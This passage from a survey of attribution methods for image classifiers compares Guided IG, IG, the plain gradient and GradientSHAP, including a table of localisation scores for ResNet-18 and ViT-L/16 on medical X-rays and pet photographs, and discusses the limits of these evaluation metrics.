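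The best number of anchors for Guided IG also depends on the test. On ImageNet, adding anchors slightly lowers the localisation AUC but improves the information curve for all three networks that Kapishnikov and colleagues tried. With 40 anchors, Guided IG did better than IG and Blur IG on every network.

The information curve requires the network to classify partly revealed images without retraining, a flaw that ROAR was designed to avoid. A method can do well by revealing a patch that the network can easily classify in isolation, even if its prediction for the full photograph depended on other evidence. Revealing solid patches probably also improves results. Grouping IG's scores into segments raised its result on ImageNet from 0.499 to 0.736, far more than any change of path did.

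### Larger networks and vision transformers

Most of these results come from networks of the 2010s. Many newer comparisons, such as the one for Reveal-IG, appear in papers that introduce one of the methods being compared. Cedro and Chlebus, who were not promoting an attribution method, studied whether larger networks have maps that match human annotations better. They included the gradient, IG and GradientSHAP.

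They trained 11 networks to answer a yes-or-no question about images from each of three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. The largest network was ViT-L/16, with 303 million parameters, and one of the smallest was ResNet-18, with 11 million. Their main measure is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the annotated region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. A random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers, which is given in the first row.

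| Network and method | COVID-19 | Pets | Collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18, gradient | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-18, IG | 0.228 | 0.347 | 0.029 |
| ViT-L/16, gradient | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.018 |
| ViT-L/16, IG | 0.214 | 0.328 | 0.023 |

The vision transformer has 27 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but its maps match the annotations slightly less well in every column. Across the study, Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests comparing networks of different sizes within the same family, including tests with two other attribution methods. The largest network was significantly better in only 11. They trained the vision transformers only from pretrained weights and converted all images to greyscale, so the result may not hold for other training methods or for colour images.

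Averaging over baselines made almost no difference to localisation here, as GradientSHAP and IG never differed by more than 0.004 on this measure for any network or dataset. The plain gradient did better than IG for all 11 networks on the COVID-19 X-rays, usually by 0.05 or more, but IG did slightly better for most networks on the other two datasets. IG may have done worse on the X-rays because it multiplies gradients by the change from the baseline, which lowers the scores of pixels whose brightness is close to the baseline's. Infected areas of a lung may contain many such pixels.

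All the scores are close to the random level, and on the collapsed lungs they are close to zero, even though most of the networks classified those X-rays fairly well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on evidence outside the annotated area, such as a chest tube, which would show that a doctor had already treated the lung. But the annotated area covers only 1.4% of the average image, so a small error in position is enough to ruin the score. The maps could also be wrong. The localisation score is the same in all of these cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Editing the suspected evidence out of the X-ray and running the network again would help to do so, much as Xu and colleagues checked the "eggnog" map against containers without a label.
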